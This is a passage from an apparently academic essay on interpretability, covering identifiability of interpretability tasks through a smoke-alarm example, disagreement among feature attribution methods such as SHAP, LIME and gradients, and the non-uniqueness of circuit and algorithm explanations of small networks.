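On this definition, explanations can be incompatible because they posit different algorithms or because they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

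Two explanations that attribute different algorithms to the same system are a clear case of conflict. Suppose a third engineer, who has only watched the alarm in ordinary use, says it follows the rule "A AND B", which requires both detectors to be on. Some real alarms work this way to avoid false alarms. Both the AND rule and the OR rule fit everything he has seen, since each gives 1 when both detectors are on and 0 when both are off, but one system can't follow both rules. If A is switched off during a fire, the OR rule predicts 1 and the AND rule predicts 0. Ruth has already made this intervention, and the result rules out AND.

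The distinction is less clear when explanations differ in location. "The smoke signal reaches the alarm through A" and "the smoke signal reaches the alarm through B" count as incompatible because they put the same simple process in different places, but both are true of the OR alarm. They contradict each other only if each adds that its route is the only one. The definition therefore includes some pairs that don't actually conflict. Even when two explanations share a goal and a strategy, we need to check what each implies about the parts it leaves out.

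### Tasks, risk and identifiability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has a more general way to write the question down. The title refers to a brain scan from 2009, in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. The paper defines an interpretability task as three things together, $(\mu, \mathcal{E}, D)$:

- $\mu$ is a distribution over queries. A query is a question about the system that has a definite answer, such as "what is the output if someone switches A off during a fire?" The distribution gives each query a weight.
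- $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of admissible explanations. It might contain circuits, probes or, for the alarm, wiring rules.
- $D$ is the measure of error, which compares an explanation's answer to a query with the system's answer.

An explanation's risk is its average error over the queries:

$$L_{\mu}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the system together with the inputs it runs on, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer derived from explanation $e$. The best explanation for the task is the one with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ reaches that minimum, apart from variants the researchers agreed in advance to treat as the same.

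There are 16 possible rules for turning two on/off inputs into an on/off output. Only four of them fit the alarm's ordinary behaviour:

| Run | Actual output | A OR B | A AND B | Only A connected | Only B connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, both detectors on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean air, both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth's run: A off, B on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Karl's run: A on, B off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

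Let $\mathcal{E}$ contain these four rules, and let $D$ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If $\mu$ covers only the two ordinary runs, all four rules have a risk of 0, so the task isn't identifiable, and observing more ordinary runs won't change that. If we add Ruth's run and weight the three runs equally, "A AND B" and "only A connected" each have a risk of 1/3, while the other two rules stay at 0. If we also add Karl's run and weight the four runs equally, the risks are 0 for "A OR B", 1/2 for "A AND B" and 1/4 for each of the others, so the task becomes identifiable.

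*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through almost the same system, but with circuits as the explanations. The candidate circuits contain A, B, both parts, or neither. In ordinary use, the first three all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no preference that treats the two parts alike can break the tie. Interventions that set each part separately settle the choice in favour of the circuit with both parts. Where nobody has made such interventions, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one.

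The paper distinguishes two sources of this problem. Underspecification means many explanations predict the same data equally well, and it mainly affects methods such as probes and feature attribution. The main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination means the system has several routes, each sufficient for the same behaviour, as the alarm does. The remedy is to ask more searching questions, usually by intervening more precisely. In a large network, where a backup route may work only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will tell the routes apart.

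Many familiar measurements fit this format. A probe's accuracy is its score on a task whose queries concern only observed activations. A circuit's faithfulness is usually its score on a task whose queries involve switching off everything outside the circuit. A probe can therefore read a concept easily from activations that a high-scoring circuit leaves out, and the two results needn't contradict each other.

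### Four ways a result can mislead

Even when two people have the same task, their results can differ for reasons that have little to do with the system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes, and the alarm can illustrate each of them:

- Estimation error is variation that comes from the sample, the random seed or the settings. If the alarm were unreliable, Ruth might hear it after removing A purely by luck, and she would have to repeat the test.
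- Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly. Suppose the engineers allow only explanations that start from a fixed number and add a score for each detector that is on. If they weight the four runs equally and use squared error, the best such explanation is 0.25 plus 0.5 per active detector. It is wrong by 0.25 on every run.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as the four rules do in ordinary use.
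- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when the quantity that someone measured isn't the one the claim is about. Anyone who watches only detector A can predict the alarm perfectly in ordinary use. It doesn't follow that the alarm depends on A, because the prediction would be just as good if only B were connected.

More data reduces estimation error but doesn't by itself solve the other three problems. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of them, but a mismatch may be easier to overlook because the measurement itself can be flawless. For example, researchers can obtain a well-defined measure of how much of an effect passes through one component of a network, and may then describe that component as the place where the mechanism is located. The measurement doesn't establish this, since another component might be able to perform the same function.

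### Pluralism about goals and rigour about claims

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this framework "reconciles pluralism about explanatory goals with rigor about explanatory claims". Researchers can choose $\mu$ and $\mathcal{E}$ to suit their purposes, so a network has no single correct explanation. Once they have fixed all three elements, the best explanation depends on the system and the task, not on anyone's preferences.

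I think claims made within one task can conflict. If Ruth and Karl agree on the queries, the admissible rules and the measure of error, and one of them says that AND has a risk of 0 when it is really 1/2, that person is wrong. A realist believes that a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should look for it. Under the framework, the realist needs evidence that singles out that algorithm, and whether the evidence can do so is the question of identifiability.

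The framework doesn't guarantee that the answers to different tasks are compatible. Suppose Ruth's task covers the ordinary runs and her own, because she cares about detector failure. Two rules have a risk of 0, and she reports the simpler one, "only B connected". Karl's task covers the ordinary runs and his own, because he cares about false alarms, and he reports "only A connected". Their aims differ, and each explanation is perfect by the standard of its own task, but the explanations contradict each other. If A is off and B is on, Ruth's rule predicts an alarm and Karl's predicts none.

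After deciding that two explanations answer different questions, we still need to look for a run of the system about which both imply a prediction, and compare the predictions. For this test, we interpret each explanation as strongly as its users do. If the predictions differ, at least one explanation is wrong about that run, whatever its purpose. In a computer system, someone can usually do that run and check the result.

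The engineers could have avoided the clash by reporting every rule that fitted. Ruth would have written "OR, or only B connected" and Karl "OR, or only A connected". The only rule on both lists is OR, which is the true one. Results from different tasks can be combined in this way when $\mathcal{E}$ contains an explanation that fits exactly. If it doesn't, the best explanation for each task may distort the system differently, as with the two models of the atomic nucleus. Then each explanation is safe to use only for the queries in its own task.

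The check for a shared prediction has limits too. Two explanations that agree on one run may disagree on another that nobody thought of. Some pairs don't make predictions about the same events. For example, an account of which past loans led the bank's network to penalise debt may not predict what happens when someone switches off a particular unit. In such cases the check finds no conflict, but it doesn't show that both accounts are true.

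### Five possible diagnoses

When two explanations seem to disagree, restating them and comparing their predictions can lead to five diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Example from the alarm | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations answer different questions | "With B on, losing A changes nothing" and "with B off, A is enough" | Keep both and state the conditions |
| The claims are in genuine conflict | "A never makes a difference" and "A alone can set off the alarm" | Find a run on which they differ and make it |
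| The evidence can't decide | OR and AND, when nobody has tested the detectors separately | Report both and look for an intervention that separates them |
| The result doesn't support the stated claim | "Watching A predicts the alarm, so the alarm depends on A" | Weaken the claim or carry out the missing test |
| The parties disagree about which aim deserves priority | Both engineers accept all four runs but disagree about which danger to deal with first | Argue about purposes and consequences |

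More than one diagnosis can apply to the same case. OR and AND conflict even while nobody can tell which is true, because whether claims conflict depends on their content, not on what anyone has found out. An explanation that is an artefact of its method usually comes under the fourth diagnosis. For example, some methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so a plausible explanation alone isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

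The bank's attribution and letter differ in aim, because they answer different questions about the applicant's income. The circuit researcher and the auditor also have different aims and methods, but their claims conflict. The researcher's stronger claim, that only debts and income matter, implies that changing only the postcode won't change the decision, and the auditor's result shows that it can. If the auditor had only compared approval rates between districts, that wouldn't have settled the matter, since people in one district may have higher debts.

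A disagreement about priority need not be verbal, even when the parties agree on every fact about the system. They can still disagree about what the engineers ought to do next, and Chalmers thinks "ought" is one of the words that can express a bedrock dispute. The method of elimination shows that running the alarm again won't settle such a disagreement, but it doesn't show that the disagreement is empty.

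### Objections to the procedure

All of this assumes that people know and state what their explanations are for, which they often don't. Méloux and colleagues point out that work in mechanistic interpretability tends to assume there is one explanation to find. Someone who assumes this has little reason to say which question the explanation answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that existing methods already involve choosing queries, admissible explanations and an error measure. Researchers needn't use the notation, but they should be able to say what they chose if asked.

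Asking afterwards creates a different problem, because a person whose claim has failed can always say they had a narrower aim. After seeing Karl's result, Ruth can say she only meant to describe fires in which B was working, and that may be true. Knoll notes that it is notoriously hard to tell people who use an expression differently from people who have slightly different beliefs about the matter. It seems sensible to look at how others used the report. If Ruth's colleagues read "A does nothing" and took A off the wall, they relied on the claim that A never makes a difference. Whatever Ruth meant, their alarm will now stay silent if B fails.

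Researchers can also choose a task that makes their preferred explanation win. Suppose Ruth admits only two rules, "A AND B" and "only B connected", and asks only about the ordinary runs and her own. "Only B connected" then has a risk of 0 and no rival, so the task is identifiable even though the explanation is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its framework doesn't prevent this. It requires researchers to report the choice, so that readers can see that the list was short and treat this as an assumption, not a finding. The paper also notes that when some explanation on the list fits exactly, dropping queries can't make a task identifiable, because every explanation that fit exactly before will still fit. So if a result looks suspiciously unique, the list of admissible explanations is a good place to look first. Dropping queries can still remove the run that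 would refute a false explanation, which is a good reason to test explanations on queries outside their own task.

The paper's framework excludes exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. If the bank wants to know whether a letter leaves the applicant less confused, it has to ask her, because the letter's risk score won't show this. The letter's claims about the network can still be checked in the same way as any others.

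Finally, researchers can disagree on substance about which aim to choose. Méloux and colleagues describe such a debate about a method that searches a network's activations for the variables of a candidate algorithm. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions of this type can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that, among other things, the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues say that clarifying the goals resolves the debate.

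That reply seems incomplete to me. It works if the explanation only has to support prediction and control, but it doesn't address the warning about mechanisms. The original disagreement returns as soon as somebody uses the explanation to say how the network normally works. It may also matter for control, because an engineer who repairs a dormant pathway may leave the one in use untouched.

Facts can also bear on the choice of aim. Ruth might object that A never comes on alone in ordinary use, so Karl's run shows something the alarm can do but never does. That is a good reason to ignore his question only if detectors rarely go off by mistake, and the engineers can look up how often they do. If it happens every month, the building's manager has a reason to care about Karl's run even though she began by asking only about fires. If both kinds of failure are common and she can afford to fix only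 one, she has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed fire, which she can't work out from the wiring diagram.

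## Why do feature attribution methods disagree about one prediction?

Ruth and Karl could settle their argument because each knew which detector they had switched. But a data scientist who runs two feature attribution methods on one prediction often doesn't know what each method held fixed or what it compared the prediction with. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this situation in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and much of the later debate starts from their study.

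### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

Krishna and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees said two methods disagreed if they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave a feature opposite signs. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other. Different scores alone didn't bother them, and 24 of the 25 said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable. They still saw a problem after making some allowance for differences in definition.

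The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top few features in two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement also requires the same position in each list.
- Sign agreement requires the same sign but not the same position.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The remaining measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how two explanations order any set of features the user cares about. Suppose one method ranks debts first, income second and time in job third, and another swaps the last two. Their feature agreement is 1, but their rank agreement is 1/3 and their rank correlation is 0.5.

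Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets: 4,937 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset, 1,000 German loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. On the neural network for the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. On news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP (a common way of computing SHAP scores) had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments of an image, while two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Too little sampling probably doesn't explain much of this disagreement, since the researchers used either enough samples that adding more would have changed little, or far more than is usually recommended.

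They then showed pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network to 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had chosen pairs that disagreed strongly, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and Gradient × Input, another of the six methods, 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about a third were based on intuition about the features. In another 23%, participants said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. One participant who wouldn't choose said it depended on whether one wanted to compare the person with a baseline or understand the model's behaviour nearby.

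Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements. Seven of those 14 used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no clear way to do so, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups to get 86%, which their introduction gives as a share of the study's participants, though it is a share of only the 14 who had encountered disagreements. The study is good evidence that people choose between explanations for poor reasons, but its samples are too small to show how many practitioners do so.

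### Shapley values and missing features

SHAP scores are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. In feature attribution, the players are the $d$ input features, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

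where $N$ is the set of all features. Put another way, we add the features one at a time, note how much the prediction changes when $j$ joins, and average that change over every possible order.

A network can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what $v(S)$ means. In their survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Two options are common. The interventional value function keeps the features in $S$ at the person's own values and draws the rest from the population, whether or not the combination is realistic:

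$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional value function draws the rest only from people who share the values in $S$:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Our example is a model with two inputs, income $x_1$ and rent $x_2$, each a standard normal variable, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model returns income and ignores rent, so $f(x) = x_1$. People who earn more tend to pay more rent, with a correlation of 0.8. We want to explain the model's prediction for a person at $(1, 1)$.

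| Features present | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Rent only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The value functions differ only in the row for rent. If we fix rent at 1 and draw income from the whole population, the average output is 0. If we look only at people whose rent is 1, their average income is 0.8. With two features there are just two orders to average over. The interventional scores are therefore

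$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0,$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4.$$

Both sets of scores are correct. The interventional scores measure how the output changes as we feed this person's values into the model, while the conditional scores measure how our best guess of the output changes as we learn those values. For example, if we learn that someone's rent is high, we can infer that their income, and so the output, is probably high too.

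The two attributions conflict if someone reads the 0.4 as evidence that the model uses rent. Running the model with rent changed from 1 to −3 shows that this reading is false, since the output is still 1. Someone could also wrongly conclude from the interventional zero that rent is unrelated to who gets a high score, but people with high rent do get higher scores on average. If $x_2$ were a protected characteristic, a regulator might well care both that the model does not use it and that average scores differ with it.

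The value functions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Interventional scores may depend on the model's output for feature combinations that rarely occur, such as a high income with a very low rent. Conditional scores avoid such combinations but require estimates of how every group of features depends on the others, which are hard to get from limited data.

### Slopes, contributions and neighbourhoods

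Missing features can't explain all of Krishna and colleagues' results, because four of their six methods start from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes. Vanilla Gradient uses the gradient at the input, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over nearby points. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the feature's change from baseline to input. Vanilla Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed much more.

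The smaller lender's formula, $s = 0.30 + 0.01\,i - 0.02\,d$, shows how methods can disagree even when nobody doubts what the model is. For the applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 12, the gradients are 0.01 and −0.02, so debts rank first. Gradient × Input gives 0.40 and −0.24, so income ranks first. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as Gradient × Input if its baseline is an applicant with no income and no debts. A gradient measures how much the next €1,000 of income or debt would change her score, while a contribution measures how much her whole income or debt has added or subtracted. If the lender's data scientists argue over which feature is "really" the most important, they are having a verbal dispute.

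Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju generalised this kind of explanation in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). They showed that eight popular methods, including all six in Krishna and colleagues' study, replace the model $f$ near an input $x_0$ with a simpler model:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big].$$

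Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models, usually linear ones, $\mathcal{Z}$ is a distribution of changes to the input, which determines what counts as "near", and $\ell$ is the error to minimise. LIME penalises differences between the outputs of $f$ and $g$, whereas gradient methods penalise differences between their slopes. This setup is close to an interpretability task in which the method, rather than the user, sets the queries and the measure of error.

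Suppose the bank's network gives the applicant who earns €41,000 a score of 0.46 at any income below €44,000 and 0.50 at any income of €44,000 or more. The gradient at her income is 0. A straight line fitted to the network's outputs between €36,000 and €46,000, with equal weight on every income, rises by about 0.004 for each extra €1,000. The gradient is the best linear description of the network very close to her income, and the fitted line is the best one over the wider range. But she would be wrong to conclude from the gradient that no raise could help her, or from the fitted line that each extra €1,000 would help a little.

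Han and colleagues also proved that no method approximates the model best in every neighbourhood, a result they call a no-free-lunch theorem. They advise choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model belonged to the simple class. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but the bank can't use it to determine which neighbourhood the applicant's question concerns.

### What the scores leave open

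Someone who knows how a method defines its scores may still be unable to work out from them what the model would do. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a person who sees only the scores can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves near the input. The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, roughly, the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

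Suppose a network scores people by income alone and gives one applicant 0.46, against an average of 0.62. Any method that satisfies completeness must attribute the difference, −0.16, to income. But networks that share those two figures can differ in whether the score rises or falls with income near this applicant's, so she can't tell from the −0.16 whether a raise would help. The problem carries over to larger models, because we can add a one-feature function like this to a model with many other inputs, and linearity requires their attributions to add as well.

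Attribution can succeed despite the theorem. If the applicant knows that the model is a weighted sum, she can get the weight exactly by dividing the score for income by the gap between her income and the average. The theorem also doesn't cover methods without completeness, such as Vanilla Gradient, which does give the local slope. The bank can still answer her question by entering a higher income and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something similar. They say that once someone has stated the task precisely, running the model repeatedly can do better than elaborate attribution methods.

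This theorem concerns what anyone can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey cite it as showing that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable, which seems to be a misreading. Two complete and linear methods could agree on every prediction and both leave the applicant guessing, so the problem would remain even if the whole field used SHAP.

### Matching the choices before comparing the scores

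Sarpong and Commey's protocol for comparing attributions is more useful here. They count a disagreement as substantive only after whoever is making the comparison has matched four things.

Feature attribution methods can disagree about a prediction because they explain different outputs of the model. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. A feature can raise the raw score for "refuse" and still lower the probability of refusal if it raises the raw score for "approve" by more. A method that explains the raw score and one that explains the probability could therefore give that feature opposite signs and both be right.

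The rent example shows why the value function matters. The baseline, or whatever the method compares the person with, can also reverse the sign of a feature's score. Suppose the average applicant at the smaller lender earns €38,000 and the average successful applicant €45,000. An income of €40,000 scores +0.02 against all applicants and −0.05 against successful ones. The data scientist who saw a bankruptcy counted both for and against a denial called it a clear disagreement, but nobody could say whether it was one without knowing the baselines.

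Approximation error is another possible source of disagreement, because most programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of the possible orders. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), which proposes a method called DAG-SHAP, estimates this error by running each method twice on every data point, with 200 sampled orders each time, and averaging the difference between the runs. Even allowing for this error, DAG-SHAP was closest to the paper's benchmark on every dataset and model. Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, though the check can't show whether the benchmark represents what a given user wants to know.

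If two programs compute Shapley values and all four things match, their scores should be the same, because the value function determines them. Any remaining difference must come from a mistake in one of the programs. Comparing different kinds of methods, such as SHAP and LIME, requires matching further choices, including LIME's neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, and amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. That seems right about the scores, but not about conclusions such as "the model uses rent".

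People often draw unsupported conclusions about a network's explanations by not naming the method that produced them. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and checked whether each network's explanations stayed the same during further training. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after that training. Under a method called LayerCAM, the regions that mattered to the network InceptionV3 before and after overlapped by 0.777, compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. Under another method, Grad-CAM++, the overlap was 0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.690 for DenseNet201. Which of these two networks had the more stable explanations therefore depended on the method, so the experiment doesn't support a claim that one is more stable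 unless the claim names the method.

### Regions where the methods agree

Instead of choosing between definitions, we can look for groups of cases in which the choice makes little difference. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement between attributions to two sources: how a method treats features that interact, and how it treats features that depend on each other statistically. Their example is the model

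$$f(X) = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4.$$

$X_1$ is normal with mean 0, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $X_4$ is normal with mean $X_3$.

For an input with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, a method that measures the effect of $X_1$ with every other feature unknown gives a score of 0, because positive and negative values of $X_2$ cancel out. A method that measures the effect with every other feature known gives 3. The Shapley value splits the interaction evenly and gives 1.5. If we compare only cases with $X_2 = 1$, the model is $3X_1$ plus terms that don't involve $X_1$, and all three methods give 3.

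Dependence between features works similarly. At $x_4 = 1$, the interventional effect of $X_4$ on its own is 2, but the conditional effect is about 2.76, because a high $X_4$ makes $X_3 = 1$ more likely. Among cases with the same $X_3$, $X_4$ gives no further information about $X_3$, so the difference disappears.

GRANITE searches for such regions automatically by repeatedly splitting the data, much as a decision tree does. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods treat missing features in the same way, any difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interaction terms. So if two such methods give a feature scores of 0 and 3, its effect depends on other features, and an analyst who used only one method would miss that.

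Reaching this agreement changes what the scores explain. Within the region $X_2 = 1$, they compare the input with other cases in that region, not with the whole population. $X_2$ gets no credit because it doesn't vary there, so its role appears only in the description of the region. The bank could then explain the effect of debts separately for low and high earners, which staff might find more useful than one score that blends the two. Splitting by region would help less with a model in which dozens of features interact smoothly, because it would require either very many regions or regions that are only roughly uniform.

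### When the models differ

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a one-author preprint, instead keeps the method fixed and changes the model. It applies SHAP to pairs of models that give the same predictions on a dataset. The rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. The scores mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between a tree-based model and a linear one. In one example, both kinds of model rate a defendant as high risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear one.

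Thackshanaramana presents this as a refutation of the assumption that models with equivalent predictions have equivalent explanations. "Equivalent" here means only that the models assign the same yes-or-no label to every case in the dataset. Their underlying scores may still differ, and they may give different answers to inputs outside the dataset, which interventional SHAP uses. Thackshanaramana also notes that SHAP scores depend only on how a model turns inputs into outputs and on the distribution of the data. So if two models' SHAP scores differ, and sampling error isn't the cause, the models give different outputs for some inputs.

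Suppose one lender approves people with above-average income and another approves people with above-average rent. In a dataset where the same people are above average on both, the lenders make the same decision about everyone. SHAP attributes the first lender's decisions entirely to income and the second's entirely to rent. Both attributions are correct because the lenders use different rules. An applicant with a high income and a low rent would be approved by the first lender and rejected by the second.

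"This model rated him high-risk because of his convictions" is compatible with "that model rated him high-risk because of his age". A conflict appears when somebody leaves out the model and says the defendant *is* high-risk because of one or the other. Neither attribution supports a claim about what makes people reoffend. The preprint is still right that, in practice, an institution that picks between two equally accurate models also picks the explanation people will receive, often without noticing.

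### Users who want a single answer

A critic could accept all of this and still object that people who use explanations want to know what was important, and that it helps them little to hear that their two contradictory lists rest on different definitions. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) accept that LIME and SHAP can differ when both are faithful, but still count such cases as explanation failures. They cite user studies in which conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust. Some users then rejected the system, and others picked an explanation for questionable reasons, such as the method's popularity.

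This objection works against anyone who thinks that naming the definitions solves the user's problem, but it doesn't show that one of the methods is wrong or that a single notion of importance would serve everybody. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that its developers can control how much explanation methods disagree. Users might then see fewer contradictory lists. But the developers would have changed the model to get that agreement, and two methods that agree can still both leave an applicant unable to tell whether a raise would help.

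Another option is to use a measure of faithfulness to choose the method, as a few of Krishna and colleagues' participants suggested. But users must then choose a measure. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such measures on tabular data, points out that there are many and that users still don't know how to proceed.

It is probably better to ask what the user will do next. An applicant who wants to know whether to wait for a raise needs the network's output at a higher income, which a ranking of features doesn't give her. An auditor who wants to know whether the network uses postcodes can look at interventional scores or swap the postcodes. Someone who wants to know whether high scores go mostly to people with high rents needs the conditional answer, even if the network doesn't use rent. Each of them can have a single answer, but only if somebody works out which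 question they are asking. At the moment, which question gets answered often depends on the software's default settings, and Bove and colleagues note that users may not understand those settings or even know they exist.

Bove and colleagues also warn that a provider could exploit this freedom to choose the explanation that suits it. But others can check a claim about what the model would do, no matter who chose the explanation. The data scientist with the two bankruptcy scores could delete the bankruptcy from the application, run the model again and see which way the result moves.

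## Can two circuits or algorithms both explain one network?

Changing the input and running the model again can settle many disputes about feature attribution, but it isn't enough to check a circuit. Two researchers can agree on what the bank would decide for every possible application and still disagree about which units compute the debt ratio, or whether any do. To compare their accounts, we need to know how researchers look for mechanistic explanations and what they count as success.

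### Two routes and two scores

Méloux and colleagues sort the methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then works out what each part computes. In "what-then-where", the researcher writes an algorithm that would do the task and then searches the network's activations for places that could hold the algorithm's intermediate results.

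The usual score for a circuit is its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit, running on its own, gives a different output from the full network:

$$\text{error}(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[S(x) = g(x)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of test inputs, $S(x)$ is the circuit's output, $g(x)$ is the network's output, and $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. An error of 0 shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on those inputs. It doesn't show what the circuit's parts compute, or that the network depends on them when the rest of the network is running too.

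The score for an algorithm is its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). Take XOR, the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR works out $P$, whether at least one input is 1, and $Q$, whether both are, and then returns 1 if $P$ is true and $Q$ is false. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain unit holds $Q$. She runs the network on (0, 0) and records that unit's activation. Then she runs it on (1, 1), but replaces the unit's activation with the recorded one. In the algorithm, the same swap leaves $P$ true and makes $Q$ false, so the output should be 1, even though both of the original inputs give 0. If the network also returns 1, that is one success. The IIA is the share of successes over all pairs of inputs:

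$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \,\in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A_s(b) = N_s(b)\big],$$

where $A_s(b)$ is the algorithm's output on input $b$ after it takes the variable's value from input $s$, and $N_s(b)$ is the network's output after the matching swap. XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs to try for each variable.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network can get a perfect score. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that had learned XOR.

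For the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 had an error of 0. They then labelled each unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 consistent labellings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tried just two formulas for XOR and found 159 ways to place the formulas' intermediate results in the network with an IIA of 1, including some for each formula. Most of these explanations were incompatible by the paper's definition, because they differed in the algorithm or its location.

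The problem grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found none. The circuit figures are too low because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement.

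Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network trained on more tasks should have less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

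But many of these explanations don't really compete. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect placements. One was "not both inputs, and at least one". Another was "neither 'both inputs' nor 'no inputs'", which means the same thing. The other two only repeat a check already in the formula. All four place "both inputs" in the same first-layer unit, and "at least one input", or its negation, in one or both of the layer's other units, so an engineer would learn much the same about that layer from any of them.

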